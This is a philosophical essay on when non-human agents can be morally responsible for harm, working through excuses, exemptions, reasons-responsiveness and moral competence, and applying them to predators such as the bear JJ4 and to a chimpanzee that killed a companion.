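# Moral Agency and Moral Competence: When a Non-Human Agent Can Be Held Responsible for Harm

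## Harm, wrongdoing and the conditions of responsibility

A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong and that others can fairly hold responsible for what it does. Ordinary adult humans are the standard case. Philosophers have generally excluded animals and very young children, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. They disagree about companies and machines. The disagreement matters in practice because blame, punishment and demands for an apology all presuppose that whatever caused the harm is a fitting target for them. Most theories of what makes something a fitting target began with human cases: adults who act under threat or in ignorance, children, and people whose upbringing or illness has damaged their judgement.

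### Three deaths

A boulder loosened by heavy rain rolls onto a walker and kills her. A lion kills a herdsman at a waterhole. A man poisons his business partner after insuring the partner's life and preparing for a month. Harm is a setback to someone's interests, and the three deaths are about equally harmful. The boulder, the lion and the poisoner all bear causal responsibility, because each brought about a death. Only the poisoner seems morally responsible, meaning he is a fitting target of blame for what he did.

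Human beings, too, can cause harm without being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She undoubtedly helped cause the explosion, but it is far from clear that she deserves blame. A small child could cause the same explosion without meeting the general requirements for moral responsibility.

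Wrongdoing is an act that violates a moral requirement that applies to the agent. The boulder does not act, so it cannot do wrong. The lion acts in some sense, but most people think no moral requirement applies to lions, so they regard the herdsman's death as harm but not wrongdoing. If the business partner had not drunk from his glass, the poisoner would have harmed nobody but would still have done something gravely wrong.

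There are different reasons not to blame someone who has caused a death. A woman who shoots a man as he is about to stab her has a justification, which is a reason why a harmful act was not wrong. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the vial has an excuse, which is a reason not to blame a moral agent for a particular wrong act. A two-year-old who picks up a loaded pistol and fires it has an exemption, because he lacks the abilities of a moral agent and so is not open to blame at all. The philosopher Gary Watson drew the contrast between excuses and exemptions in these terms. The nurse's excuse covers only that injection, and if she ignores a correct label next week, she is as open to blame as any of her colleagues. An exemption applies to everything a person does while it lasts, and it may be temporary or permanent. On the usual view, it would be a mistake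 to call a lion that kills someone "excused", because that suggests that lions owe people restraint and that this one is not to blame for failing to show it on this occasion.

### Agents and patients

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong and whose interests count morally. A newborn baby is a patient but not an agent, and the philosopher Tom Regan argued that the same is true of many animals. Clear examples of agents that are not patients are harder to find, because every undisputed moral agent is a human being with interests. The definitions still allow for them, since being a patient depends on having interests, while being an agent depends on abilities such as understanding a moral demand and acting on it. A company might be an example, because one can hold that it does wrong without holding that dissolving it injures it in the way that killing injures a person. A machine that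 understood moral demands but felt nothing would be another, if such a machine is possible.

On the standard conception, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026), a moral agent must be both an agent and a proper object of praise and blame. *Letting Animals Off the Hook* (Delon, 2024) illustrates the difference between agency and moral agency with children on a playground and dogs in a park. If they fight, an adult may reprimand them, but a reprimand does not by itself attribute moral responsibility, and any blame goes to the parents or the owner. Children differ from dogs in that they will normally become moral agents, and adults treat them partly as the moral agents they are becoming. Mark Rowlands has proposed a category between mere agents and moral agents, the moral subject, which sometimes acts for moral reasons but is not responsible for what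 it does.

### Knowledge and control

Aristotle gave the oldest account of responsibility that philosophers still use. In the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that praise and blame belong to voluntary acts, and that force and ignorance make an act involuntary. A sailor carried off course by the wind is moved by force, and someone who thrusts a spear in the mistaken belief that its point is covered acts in ignorance. An act is voluntary only if it starts in the agent and the agent knows the particular circumstances.

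Under both conditions, an agent who caused his own incapacity can still be responsible. Aristotle notes that some lawgivers doubled the penalty for offences people committed while drunk, because the drinker could have stayed sober. Carolina Sartorio formulates a modern version of this idea, in which an agent who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, if he was or should have been aware of the likely consequences. This principle also explains how someone can be responsible for an outcome, such as a death, and not only for an act, such as filling a glass.

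The two conditions, knowledge and control, are too weak as a test for non-humans. Aristotle says that children and animals share in voluntary action but not in choice, which for him follows deliberation. The lion attacks the herdsman without being forced to, and it knows that it is attacking something. Something more than basic knowledge and control must therefore separate the lion from the poisoner, and modern accounts differ over what that is.

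### Blame as a response to ill will

Moritz Schlick proposed in 1930 that agents are responsible if praise and blame, or reward and punishment, can influence them, and J. J. C. Smart developed this view in 1961. The account is simple, but a dog that stops stealing food after a few scoldings seems to meet the condition as well as a thief does. R. Jay Wallace objects that the account also misdescribes blame. We blame a particular person for a wrong they have done, whereas a policy of influence applies to anyone whom the treatment might affect. In exceptional cases, such a policy could even justify blaming someone known to be innocent.

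P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) started from the feelings that Schlick and Smart had left out. Strawson called responses such as resentment, indignation and gratitude "reactive attitudes". If two people injure you in exactly the same way, one by accident and the other out of contempt, your resentment towards them will differ. Strawson argued that this is because resentment is a response to quality of will, meaning the good will, ill will or indifference towards others that an act expresses. Resentment includes a demand for due regard, and on Strawson's account an excuse works by showing that the person never ignored that demand, as someone who injured you by accident can do.

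An exemption cancels the demand that an agent show regard for others. Strawson thought we tend to take what he called the objective attitude towards young children, people with severe mental illness and those who wholly lack a moral sense. We think about how to manage, treat or train them, and we stop expecting regard from them. Most people already see a dangerous lion this way.

Strawson's critics worry that he makes responsibility depend too much on what people happen to feel. If being responsible is just being the target of a community's reactive attitudes, then a community that resents its livestock cannot be making a mistake. Wallace accepts that the facts about responsibility depend on human practices, but points out that those practices include their own standard of fairness. On his view, any practice of blame can be judged by whether it is fair to its targets, which depends on what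 they are able to do.

### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

For a long time philosophers understood the relevant ability as the power to do otherwise, and they argued over whether anybody has it if the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt tried to show that responsibility does not require it. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, and he can and will interfere with Jones's thinking if Jones shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones decides on his own to perform the action, so Black does nothing. It seems that Jones could not have done otherwise and is still responsible. Opponents ask how Black can tell in advance what Jones will do. If some earlier sign guarantees Jones's decision, the example assumes determinism, which was the point in dispute. If nothing guarantees it, Jones may have had an alternative after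 all.

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza took from Frankfurt the idea that responsibility depends on the process that actually produces an act, which they call the mechanism. An agent has guidance control when the mechanism is the agent's own and responds to reasons. They test for responsiveness by holding the mechanism fixed and considering whether the behaviour would change if the reasons were different. A man under hypnosis would do the same thing whatever reasons there were against it. In Frankfurt's example, Jones's ordinary deliberation would have responded to better reasons, even though Black stood ready to override it.

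Fischer and Ravizza divide reasons-responsiveness into receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to turn that recognition into choice and action. Their standard for receptivity is fairly demanding. The agent must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, though it need not recognise every good reason. For example, somebody who accepts that a price of 1,000 dollars is reason enough not to buy a ticket should also accept that 2,000 dollars is. The pattern must include some moral reasons, which excludes agents with no grasp of morality. They ask much less of reactivity, requiring only that the mechanism would react to a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation.

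Several critics, including Watson, Alfred Mele and Michael McKenna, have attacked the contrast between the two parts. A woman might be so afraid of open spaces that only a fire would get her out of her house. She passes because she would react to one reason, yet it seems harsh to blame her for missing a funeral. The objection seems partly right. Evidence that a being can recognise a reason is not evidence that it can act on it, so each ability needs its own test.

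### Moral competence

JoJo, a character in a story by Susan Wolf (1987), satisfies many of these conditions, yet it seems doubtful that he should be blamed. His father, an evil dictator, raised him to be the same kind of ruler. JoJo imprisons and tortures his subjects. Nobody forces him to do this; he wants to, and he is content to be a person who wants to. Wolf argues that it may still be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. He lacks moral competence, also called normative competence, which is the ability to recognise moral considerations and to act on them because they are moral.

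Competence in this sense differs from moral performance, which is morally acceptable behaviour whatever produces it. JoJo might treat his prisoners decently because his generals would otherwise rebel, which would improve his performance but not his competence. A decent person who gives in to temptation is competent but performs badly. Competence also does not require careful reflection at the moment of acting, since that requirement would excuse a large part of humanity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on animals points out, adults often act from rage or habit, and "I was overcome by emotion" is usually a poor defence.

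Philosophers who accept the competence condition have two separate arguments for it. Wallace argues that blame exposes people to harm, and that it is unfair to do this to someone who could not grasp the demand he failed to meet. Neil Levy and David Shoemaker argue instead from what the act means. A person who cannot understand a norm may fail to respect others, but he cannot flout the norm, and blame is a response to flouting.

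Attributionists, including T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, reject the condition. They argue that JoJo's victims have reason to resent him because his conduct expresses a judgement that their suffering does not matter, and he holds that judgement wherever he got it. Some attributionists describe blame as a kind of protest, which can be legitimate even when its target will never understand it. Attributionists would blame more agents than Wolf would, but not everything that causes harm. A being that, unlike JoJo, had no views about what counts as a reason would express no judgement to protest against.

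### Three senses of responsibility

Some of these disputes may persist because "responsible" has more than one meaning. Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) distinguished three, each with its own conditions.

Attributability concerns character. An attitude or act is attributable to someone if it expresses what she deeply cares about or is committed to, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain. Shoemaker's example is a serial killer's mother who judges her son worthless but cannot stop caring for him. Her devotion reflects her character, even though she cannot give reasons for it.

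Answerability concerns judgement, and it requires that a person can give her reasons and that others can sensibly ask for them. Others ask an answerable agent why she did this instead of something else, so she must also be able to see the reasons for acting differently. In Shoemaker's story *Anniversary*, George misses his wife Martha's hints every year and brings her carnations, the flowers she likes least. Martha is disappointed in him, and George can explain his choice.

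Accountability concerns regard for other people, and the response that goes with it is anger. In *Cheating*, Martha finds proof that George has been having several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Someone who is angry in this way demands that the offender acknowledge what he did to the other person. Shoemaker argues that this anger makes sense only if the offender has enough empathy to take that person's point of view.

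*Precis for Responsibility from the Margins* (Shoemaker, 2018) argues that the abilities behind the three senses of responsibility vary independently. Shoemaker thinks many adults with mild intellectual disabilities are accountable, because they can feel what they have done to someone, but not answerable, because they have trouble weighing reasons. If he is right, there may be no single answer to whether a given being is responsible.

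Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same main title, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. To be responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to a demand to justify it, which is why nobody is responsible for her height or her heartbeat. An obsessive-compulsive disorder can explain much of what someone does and feels without making her responsible for it, so Smith concludes that mere attributability is too weak to count as responsibility. She argues that George is answerable in both stories because his conduct in each reflects his own judgements about what matters. Martha reacts more strongly in the second story because his offence is worse, and explaining her reaction doesn't require a second kind of responsibility. This is a good objection to the two stories, but it is weaker against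 the later argument about people with different disabilities, because there the abilities themselves differ from one person to another.

### Six questions

The accounts disagree about which condition matters most, but together they tell an investigator what to find out about anything that has caused harm:

1. Did it act?
2. Did it know what it was doing?
3. Could it grasp that the act was wrong, and not only that it was forbidden or punished?
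4. Could it have held back for that reason?
5. Did a norm apply to it, and had it an acceptable alternative?
6. Can it answer for the act and understand blame?

The questions about acting and knowing go back to Aristotle. The question about grasping wrongness comes from Wolf and Wallace, and its second half excludes the scolded dog, which passes Schlick's test. The question about holding back concerns what Fischer and Ravizza call reactivity, applied to moral reasons in particular. The fifth question comes from the definitions of wrongdoing and justification. The last comes from Strawson's idea that to blame someone is to make a demand of them, and from Shoemaker's accounts of answerability and accountability.

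In general, a negative answer excuses an agent if the failure is temporary and exempts it if the inability is lasting. Someone who kills while sleepwalking has an excuse because they were not acting that night, whereas a boulder is exempt because it never acts. The fifth question is an exception. If no norm applies, there is no wrongdoing to excuse, and if every alternative was unacceptable, the agent will often have a justification.

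Not every philosopher would require six positive answers. An attributionist would blame JoJo despite his failure on the third question. Talbert (2016), reviewing Shoemaker's *Responsibility from the Margins*, doubts that blame depends on the prospect of getting through to anybody. People feel justified anger at the dead and at committed Mafiosi who will not listen. His examples suggest that the sixth question should concern the abilities the agent had at the time of the act, not whether anyone later obtains an apology. Sceptics such as Derk Pereboom go further and deny that anyone deserves blame in the traditional sense, however normal their abilities. If their argument works, it applies to the poisoner as much as to the lion, but the differences between the two remain.

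The poisoner meets all six conditions. He acted, since he filled the glass himself in order to kill, and nobody jogged his arm or hypnotised him. Because he foresaw that the drink would kill, he is responsible for the death as well as for the pouring. He also knew what he was doing, since he had read what the dose would do and knew who would drink it. If he had mistaken the powder for sugar, he would have an excuse, unless the mistake was careless.

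It takes more to show that the poisoner understood that killing his partner was wrong. Buying the poison under a false name proves only that he feared the police. Better evidence is that he spent a month persuading himself that his partner had cheated him, which he would hardly have needed to do if prison had been his only worry. He also knows that a change in the law would not have made the killing acceptable. He had already shown that he could hold back when he put the plan off for a week because the partner's young daughter had come to dinner and he could not bring himself to do it in front of her. Postponing it because a policeman was sitting at the next table would have shown much less, since a man with no moral sense might have done the same.

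The norm against killing applies to him as to any adult. His partner was no threat to anyone, and although the firm was losing money, he could have sold his share or gone bankrupt. Avoiding those unpleasant outcomes was not a reason to kill.

The poisoner can also answer for what he did. If someone asks why he poisoned a man instead of accepting the loss, he understands the question and can give a reason, though a bad one. When the widow confronts him, he knows that she wants him to acknowledge what he took from her as well as to suffer for it. If he refuses to acknowledge it, she can blame him for that too. If he dies before the trial, she will never get her answer, but her resentment is still not mistaken, because he was able to understand her demand when he filled the glass.

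## A predator that kills

A lion that has not eaten for four days stalks a gazelle, brings it down and grips its throat until it stops breathing. The lion acts, and does so skilfully, freezing when the gazelle looks up and turning when it turns. It also knows something of what it is doing, since it treats the gazelle as food rather than as a rival, but it may not understand that it is ending another creature's life. The lion resembles the poisoner only in these respects. There is no good evidence that a lion has ever spared a gazelle because killing it would be wrong. When lions break off hunts, the likely reasons are sharp horns or a chase that has gone on too long. It also would not make sense to ask the lion to give its reasons or to acknowledge what it took from the gazelle.

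It is harder to say whether any norm against killing applies to the lion, and whether it had an acceptable alternative. Philosophers who agree that the lion is not a murderer give quite different answers to these questions, so they disagree about why.

### The bear JJ4

People may be less calm about predators when the victim is human. On 5 April 2023 a female brown bear known as JJ4 killed Andrea Papi, a 26-year-old runner, on a mountainside in Trentino, in the Italian Alps. DNA from the scene identified her. She had injured a father and son in the same area in 2020, but administrative judges stopped the province from killing her after that attack.

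After Papi's death, the president of the province, Maurizio Fugatti, again ordered her killed. Rangers caught her alive later that month and put her in an enclosure near Trento, while animal protection groups fought the order in court. In July 2023 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, suspended the order as disproportionate, because the province had not shown that confining her or moving her to a sanctuary would fail to protect the public. In 2025 she went to a bear park in the Black Forest in Germany.

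The official reasons concerned danger. European law strictly protects brown bears and lets a government kill one only for certain purposes, including public safety, and only if there is no satisfactory alternative. Guilt is not part of that test. The 2020 attack counted against JJ4 as evidence that she might attack again. A judge sentencing a man for his second assault also considers the first, but may think it makes him more culpable as well as more dangerous.

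The court's objection also concerned public safety. The judges called the order disproportionate because killing JJ4 went further than safety required, not because it was more than she deserved. A strong fence would not have helped settle a dispute about what she deserved, just as locking up the poisoner does not settle what he deserves. The officials and judges took what Strawson called the objective attitude toward JJ4, and nobody accused her of lacking regard for runners.

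### Three explanations

In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Tom Regan argued that a predator cannot do wrong. *The Predation Argument* (Fink 2005) quotes his passage on wolves and sheep at length. Regan held that only moral agents can have duties, because only they have the abilities needed to be accountable for what they do. A wolf cannot apply impartial reasons to its decisions, so it is not a moral agent and has no duty to respect a sheep's rights. The sheep does have rights on Regan's view, but the wolf does not violate them by killing it, because only a being with duties can violate rights. Christine Korsgaard would also exempt the wolf, because she ties morality to a kind of self-government that she finds only in humans.

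Stephen Sapontzis, whose objection Fink also reports, thinks that Regan's argument confuses whether an act is wrong with whether the agent is responsible for it. A small child who torments a cat may be too young to understand that she ought to stop. Her age affects whether we hold her responsible, but we still think that tormenting the cat was wrong. We judge the acts of a criminally insane person the same way. By the same reasoning, a cat that torments a bird does something wrong, even though the cat doesn't know it and nobody should hold it accountable.

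Sapontzis is right that a lack of moral agency rules out blame more clearly than it rules out wrongness. But his examples need not be described as wrongdoing. One can say that the child caused harm that any adult in the room had a duty to stop, without adding that she broke a requirement she was unable to follow. Under either description, the predator is not a murderer, since murder requires guilt and both sides agree that the cat has none.

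Borchert and Dewey, in *In Praise of Animals*, explain the predator's innocence without denying that it can act for moral reasons. (The published version of 2023 gives Dewey's name as Rumana.) They start with Scarlett, a cat that went into a burning building to save her five kittens. Burns to her eyelids left her unable to open her eyes. They hold that an agent is praiseworthy if it acts for the reasons that make the act right. Scarlett acted because the fire would hurt her kittens, which is also why saving them was right.

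An obvious objection to praising Scarlett is that she had no idea she was doing the right thing. Borchert and Dewey answer with Nomy Arpaly's discussion of Huckleberry Finn, who believes he is obliged to turn in the runaway slave Jim but cannot bring himself to do it. Huck thinks he is being weak, yet he seems to deserve praise because he responds to Jim's humanity and to their friendship. If Huck can earn praise while his moral judgement is mistaken, it is hard to see why Scarlett should need a moral judgement to earn it. Readers who think praise requires an interest in doing right will not be persuaded, and Borchert and Dewey admit that they have little to say to them.

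If a cat can deserve praise, it seems a wolf can deserve blame, but Borchert and Dewey argue that wild predators usually face moral dilemmas, which make it unclear, or even indeterminate, whether they act wrongly. A wolf that kills a young deer does something appalling, but wolves that stopped hunting, or picked their prey more carefully, would risk starvation. Borchert and Dewey think that people in most parts of the world were in a similar position in the eighteenth century, when they needed meat to get enough protein. Many people can now get it from plants, so they no longer have that defence.

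A predator that must kill or starve faces a dilemma, which gives it a weaker defense than a justification would. The woman who shot a man about to stab her was justified partly because he was threatening her life, but the gazelle threatens nobody. A lion also has to kill a great many animals over the years to stay alive, and nobody would accept a hungry human killing that many people to survive. Necessity clearly shows only that it would be strange to demand that the lion starve.

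The appeal to necessity also does not cover killing that has nothing to do with food. A male lion that takes over a pride may kill the cubs of the rival he has driven out, though he would not starve if he left them alone. Borchert and Dewey accept that a negative attitude towards the lion may be fitting in this case. They add that a lion could be blameworthy without being a proper object of human blame, since people have no standing in the affairs of lions.

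The ethologist Marc Bekoff and the philosopher Jessica Pierce offer a different explanation in *Wild Justice* (2009). They think that many animals follow moral norms, including norms of fairness and mutual help, but that each species has its own. They call animals moral agents "within the limited context of their own communities" (quoted in Delon). In Bekoff's studies of play, for example, large dogs hold back with smaller ones, and other dogs tend to exclude those that are too aggressive. Wolf morality might likewise govern how wolves treat each other, but it does not cover how they treat deer. On this account, a wolf could wrong another member of its pack but not its prey.

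The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two difficulties for this view. The first comes from a well-known case in which a gorilla named Binti Jua, at Brookfield Zoo in Illinois, cradled an unconscious three-year-old boy who had fallen into her enclosure and kept the other gorillas away from him. People called her heroic, but it is hard to see how that could be right if her moral agency applies only within gorilla society. The second is that humans could use the same limit to defend whatever they do to animals. Bekoff and Pierce might reply that human morality, unlike wolf morality, happens to include other species. But then the protection of animals would depend on what human communities already accept, and a community that had never cared about animals could not be wrong to torture them.

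### A cat, some orcas and a dolphin

The three explanations agree about a hungry lion, so other cases are needed to distinguish them. A cat that has just eaten catches a sparrow, plays with it for ten minutes and leaves it dead on the doorstep. Necessity cannot explain why the cat is innocent, because the cat had been fed and would be fed again that evening. Saying that instinct left it no choice does not support the necessity explanation, because that is a claim about what the cat was able to do, not about whether its alternatives were acceptable. Regan's explanation still applies, because a cat cannot weigh impartial reasons whether or not it is hungry.

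The argument from separate communities also holds, at least for a stray. It is less clear for a pet, which shares a household with humans and learns some of their rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dorna Behdadi argues that the people and animals in a house can share practices of holding one another responsible. If a cat and its owner belong to the same community, the fact that the sparrow is not a cat is no longer enough to determine which norms apply.

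Orcas sometimes throw seals into the air and catch them again before eating them. Necessity is a defence for only part of this behaviour, because orcas have to eat but apparently don't have to torment the seals first. If the throwing teaches their young to hunt, some of it may also be necessary, but throwing done only for amusement doesn't have that defence.

Borchert and Dewey believe that very many animals can track the pain of others, and that blameworthiness involves a failure to respond to moral reasons. An orca that notices the seal's distress and carries on for fun therefore looks blameworthy on their account. They could accept this uncomfortable result and repeat that humans should not be the ones to blame it.

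Under Regan's explanation, the orcas are still not to blame if they cannot consider the seal's interests impartially. Their intelligence does not show that they can, because an animal may be good at predicting what a seal will do without being able to treat the seal's pain as a reason to stop. Under Bekoff and Pierce's explanation, the orcas are not to blame either, because seals are not members of the pod. But that would be true however long the torment lasted and however well the orcas understood it, which seems too generous.

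In *The Predation and Procreation Problems*, Bruers (2015) imagines dolphins slightly more intelligent than real ones, with a fully developed morality, that still kill fish for food. These dolphins are moral agents with duties, so Regan cannot clear them on the grounds that they lack moral agency. Yet Bruers's intuition is that they may hunt if they have nothing else to eat. If he is right, something other than a lack of moral agency must make their hunting permissible.

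The boundary of the dolphins' community is unlikely to justify killing fish. A dolphin with full moral understanding could ask why a fish's pain should matter less because the fish is not a dolphin, and "that is our custom" would be a poor answer. Dolphins' need to eat fish is a better answer, but it holds only as long as the need does. Bruers himself thinks there would be a duty to intervene once healthy vegan food for predators was feasible.

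Necessity alone does not make harm permissible. A patient who will die without a new heart, for example, may not take one from an unwilling donor. Bruers therefore proposes that harmful behaviour is permissible if it is necessary, natural (it arose from blind evolution) and normal (it is common). Forced transplants are not permissible under this proposal because they did not arise from evolution.

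The weak part of this proposal is its appeal to nature. Fink points out, in answer to a similar argument, that it is also natural for the strong to dominate the weak. Bruers tries to give naturalness moral importance by connecting it with biodiversity, which would fall sharply if every predator had to stop hunting. Biodiversity may be a good reason to want predators in the world, but it is an odd justification for eating a particular fish. It would be simpler to say that a dolphin's life matters more than a fish's, but Bruers cannot easily say this because he wants a principle that does not rank animals by species or by moral agency.

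Regan's explanation largely accounts for why real predators are not responsible for the harm they do. It applies to the cat, the orcas and the lion that kills cubs, and to JJ4, whether she was hunting, startled or protecting her young when she met Papi. But it depends on a claim about what animals can do, which philosophers now dispute. *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?* (Simoneau-Gilbert, 2025) is a doctoral thesis about that claim. If orcas turned out to have moral competence, Regan's explanation would no longer excuse them, and necessity would excuse the hunting but not the torment.

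### The harm that remains

McMahan argues in *The Moral Problem of Predation* that predation is bad and that people have a moral reason to prevent it, although predators do nothing wrong. He mentions a video in which adult water buffalo drive off lions that are about to kill a calf. Viewers side with the buffalo and are relieved when the calf escapes, even though they know that the lions are neither immoral nor cruel and may now go hungry.

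The argument starts from the claims that suffering is bad for whoever experiences it and that anyone who can prevent it has some reason to do so. Most people accept that they should not make an animal suffer if they can avoid it without sacrificing anything, because its suffering is bad. If so, that suffering is bad whatever causes it. McMahan quotes Martha Nussbaum's remark that a painful death is as bad for a gazelle when a tiger inflicts it as when a human does. A predator also deprives its prey of whatever good life the prey would otherwise have had. *Nature without Suffering* (2024), a paper on changing predators genetically, cites an estimate that predation accounts for 55 per cent of deaths among land vertebrates.

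McMahan argues that there is a reason to prevent predation, but that other considerations may outweigh it. He does not claim that anyone has a duty to start preventing it now. He also thinks the reason not to cause suffering is generally stronger than the reason to prevent it, so for people who pay for factory farming, it is a more serious matter than predation.

Regan rejected even the modest conclusion. He held that people have a duty to help animals whose rights someone is violating, but that a wolf violates nobody's rights, so this duty does not require anyone to defend the sheep. Fink answers that nobody reasons like this when a wild animal attacks a human being. The case of Papi supports him. A passer-by who could safely have driven off the bear would have had strong reason to do so, and the bear's lack of duties would not have excused him for failing to help. If the attacker's innocence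 does not cancel the reason to help a man, it cannot by itself cancel the reason to help a sheep.

McMahan says people might eventually reduce predation in two ways. They could let predatory species die out gradually, preferably by sterilising them, or they could alter the genes of carnivores so that their descendants ate plants. *Nature without Suffering* recommends the second method, though nobody can do it yet. Fink notes that predators would starve if people simply chased them away from their prey, and both methods avoid this problem.

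The most common objection is that interfering with predation would make things worse. Without predators, herbivores would multiply until they ran out of food, and more of them would die slowly from hunger and disease. McMahan accepts that this rules out almost any attempt at present, but denies that it always will. He recalls that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from splitting atoms as "moonshine". People might one day use painless contraceptives instead of predators to control the number of herbivores.

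Some decisions about predators have to be made before the science improves. On an island in Lake Superior, inbreeding had weakened the wolves and the moose were increasing, so three ecologists proposed bringing in new wolves for the health of the ecosystem. McMahan objects that they did not mention the suffering of the moose. He grants that the moose might suffer even more without wolves, but if it became possible to limit moose numbers by sterilisation, he thinks lower cost would be almost the only reason left to prefer wolves.

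Another objection is that a species has value in itself, so the world would lose something if the last Siberian tiger died, even if no animal were worse off. McMahan agrees, but he doubts that this value is always very great. He imagines an ugly, nearly extinct carnivore that has no ecological importance and preys only on the people of one remote region. It is hard to believe those people ought to let it keep eating them to preserve the species. He argues that if human suffering can outweigh the value of a species, animal suffering can too.

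The last step assumes that animal suffering counts for nearly as much as human suffering. Many people would say that it counts for less, because animals have a lower moral status. McMahan asks them to consider an orphaned newborn whose mental abilities will never develop and who has only months to live. The baby lacks whatever abilities give people a higher status than dogs, such as self-consciousness or autonomy. Yet few would say that her pain matters less than an adult's. The example is effective against anyone who bases status on mental abilities, but someone who thinks that being human matters in itself can still hold that the baby's pain counts for more than a dog's. McMahan replies that, as far as he knows, nobody has plausibly explained why being human should matter in itself.

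Regan also held that people should let wild animals be, out of respect for their competence to run their own lives. McMahan thinks this confuses species with individuals. Gazelles as a species manage well enough, but a particular gazelle would do much better with help, and in some species only about one in a hundred animals born lives to adulthood. He compares predation with the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, where leaving people alone did not respect their self-determination because one group was killing the other. The comparison is weaker than he needs, since stopping the killers in Rwanda was urgent partly because they were doing wrong.

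The ecologist Paul Falkowski told McMahan that if wolves starve, the deer become too numerous. This is a serious objection, and a version of the worry about making things worse. Falkowski also told him that his values were "not the values of nature". That is a mistake, because ecologists can predict what will happen if the wolves disappear, but ecology cannot show whether the result would be good or bad. For now, ignorance of ecosystems is the best reason to leave most predators alone, and it would remain a good reason even if every other objection to McMahan failed.

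People can also hold the harm an animal does against the animal itself. According to Delon, Jared Piazza, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found in *Cruel Nature* (2014) that people grant less moral standing to animals they see as harmful to humans, and that this effect is independent of the animals' intelligence or sentience. Seeing an animal as benevolent has the opposite effect. These judgements concern the animal as a moral patient, and a tendency to do harm has no obvious bearing on how much its interests count, since a bear feels pain whether or not it is dangerous.

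Philosophers who want to call animals moral agents usually mean it as a compliment, but Delon warns that if lions and orcas can be good, they can presumably also be wicked. This view could worsen attitudes to coyotes and wolves, which farmers already regard as a nuisance. Distinguishing danger from guilt protects such animals in practice. JJ4's record was a reason for the province to keep her away from people, but not for anyone to care less about her welfare in captivity.

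## A chimpanzee that kills a companion

Duane was a wild chimpanzee who had once been the alpha male of his community. He took to leading females away from the group to isolate them and dominate them for sex. When he tried this with a female called Lola, she seems to have misunderstood him and presented herself for mating where they were, but he wanted her to leave with him. After several failed attempts to make her follow, he beat her and threw her out of a tree, and she died of her injuries.

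In *Becoming Wild* (2020), Carl Safina describes the killing as murderous rage born of frustration, because it otherwise makes no sense for a male to kill a fertile female. This is a single incident, and Safina infers the rage from what Duane did, but the inference is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the killing as a test case for whether animals can act wrongly.

Most of the reasons for clearing the lion do not apply to Duane. He did not need to kill Lola in order to eat. She belonged to his own community, so chimpanzee morality would have covered her even if it extends only to group members. The remaining defence is Regan's claim that animals lack the abilities of a moral agent.

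Duane had some of those abilities. He acted, and he was pursuing a goal that Lola frustrated. Chimpanzees are volatile, but they can inhibit their impulses and foresee many effects of their actions. An animal that spends much of its life in trees presumably knows that a fall hurts, even if it does not know that a fall can kill. It is much less clear whether Duane broke any norm or could have understood that he was doing wrong.

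### Norms among chimpanzees

A social norm is an informal rule about what is acceptable in a group. Running for shelter when it rains is only a shared habit, because nobody holds it against someone who stays out.

The evidence closest to Duane's case concerns infants. Chimpanzees tolerate behavior from their group's infants that they would not accept from older animals. Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues (2015) showed captive chimpanzees videos of chimpanzees killing an infant, adults fighting, and a group hunting monkeys. The captive chimpanzees looked longer at the infanticide than at the fights or the hunts. This makes it less likely that they were reacting only to violence between chimpanzees or only to killing, and suggests they may have a norm against harming infants.

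But animals also look longer at what surprises them, so a chimpanzee that has rarely seen an infant killed might stare out of surprise rather than disapproval. Signs of protest, or attempts to stop a real attack, would be better evidence of a norm. Lola was also an adult, so a norm protecting infants would not have applied to her.

Other studies concern conformity. Erica van de Waal and colleagues (2013) taught some groups of vervet monkeys to prefer blue corn and others to prefer pink. Infants learned their group's preference, and monkeys that moved to a group with the opposite preference switched to it, even though both colours were available. The switch need not involve a norm, because a newcomer may assume that the locals know which food is good.

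Two female chimpanzees who joined a group in a zoo provide slightly better evidence. The group's females had a habit of walking with crossed arms, which made walking less efficient. One newcomer took up the habit soon after she arrived and the other did not, and the one who did later appeared better integrated. The group may have rewarded her for conforming. With only two animals, however, it is equally possible that she was more sociable, which would explain both why she copied the habit and why she integrated better.

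Some researchers, including Riedl and colleagues (2012), think that a group has norms only if third parties punish those who break them. Such punishment is worth looking for because a victim who hits back may only be defending himself, whereas a bystander with nothing at stake seems to be responding to the breach. In economic games, people will give up money to punish a player who has cheated someone else.

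The evidence for third-party punishment in animals is mixed at best. The clearest case may be the cleaner wrasse, a fish that eats parasites off larger "client" fish. Some cleaners cheat by eating the client's mucus, and males chase away females that do this. But the male probably loses a meal too when the client swims off, so he isn't a disinterested third party.

Critics of the chimpanzee experiments argue that researchers such as Riedl and colleagues define punishment too narrowly and so may miss some forms of it. People may also be less eager to punish on behalf of strangers than the games suggested, and their eagerness varies between cultures. The absence of punishment by bystanders is therefore only weak evidence that a group has no norms, although such punishment is strong evidence of a norm where it occurs.

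Evan Westra and colleagues (2024) define norms without requiring it. They define a social norm as a socially maintained pattern of conformity in a community, where members conform at least partly because others reward them for it or penalise them for deviating. The rewards can include company, status and help from a mother who steers her young towards the usual behaviour. If the zoo chimpanzees accepted the newcomer because she walked with crossed arms as they did, walking that way was a norm in their group.

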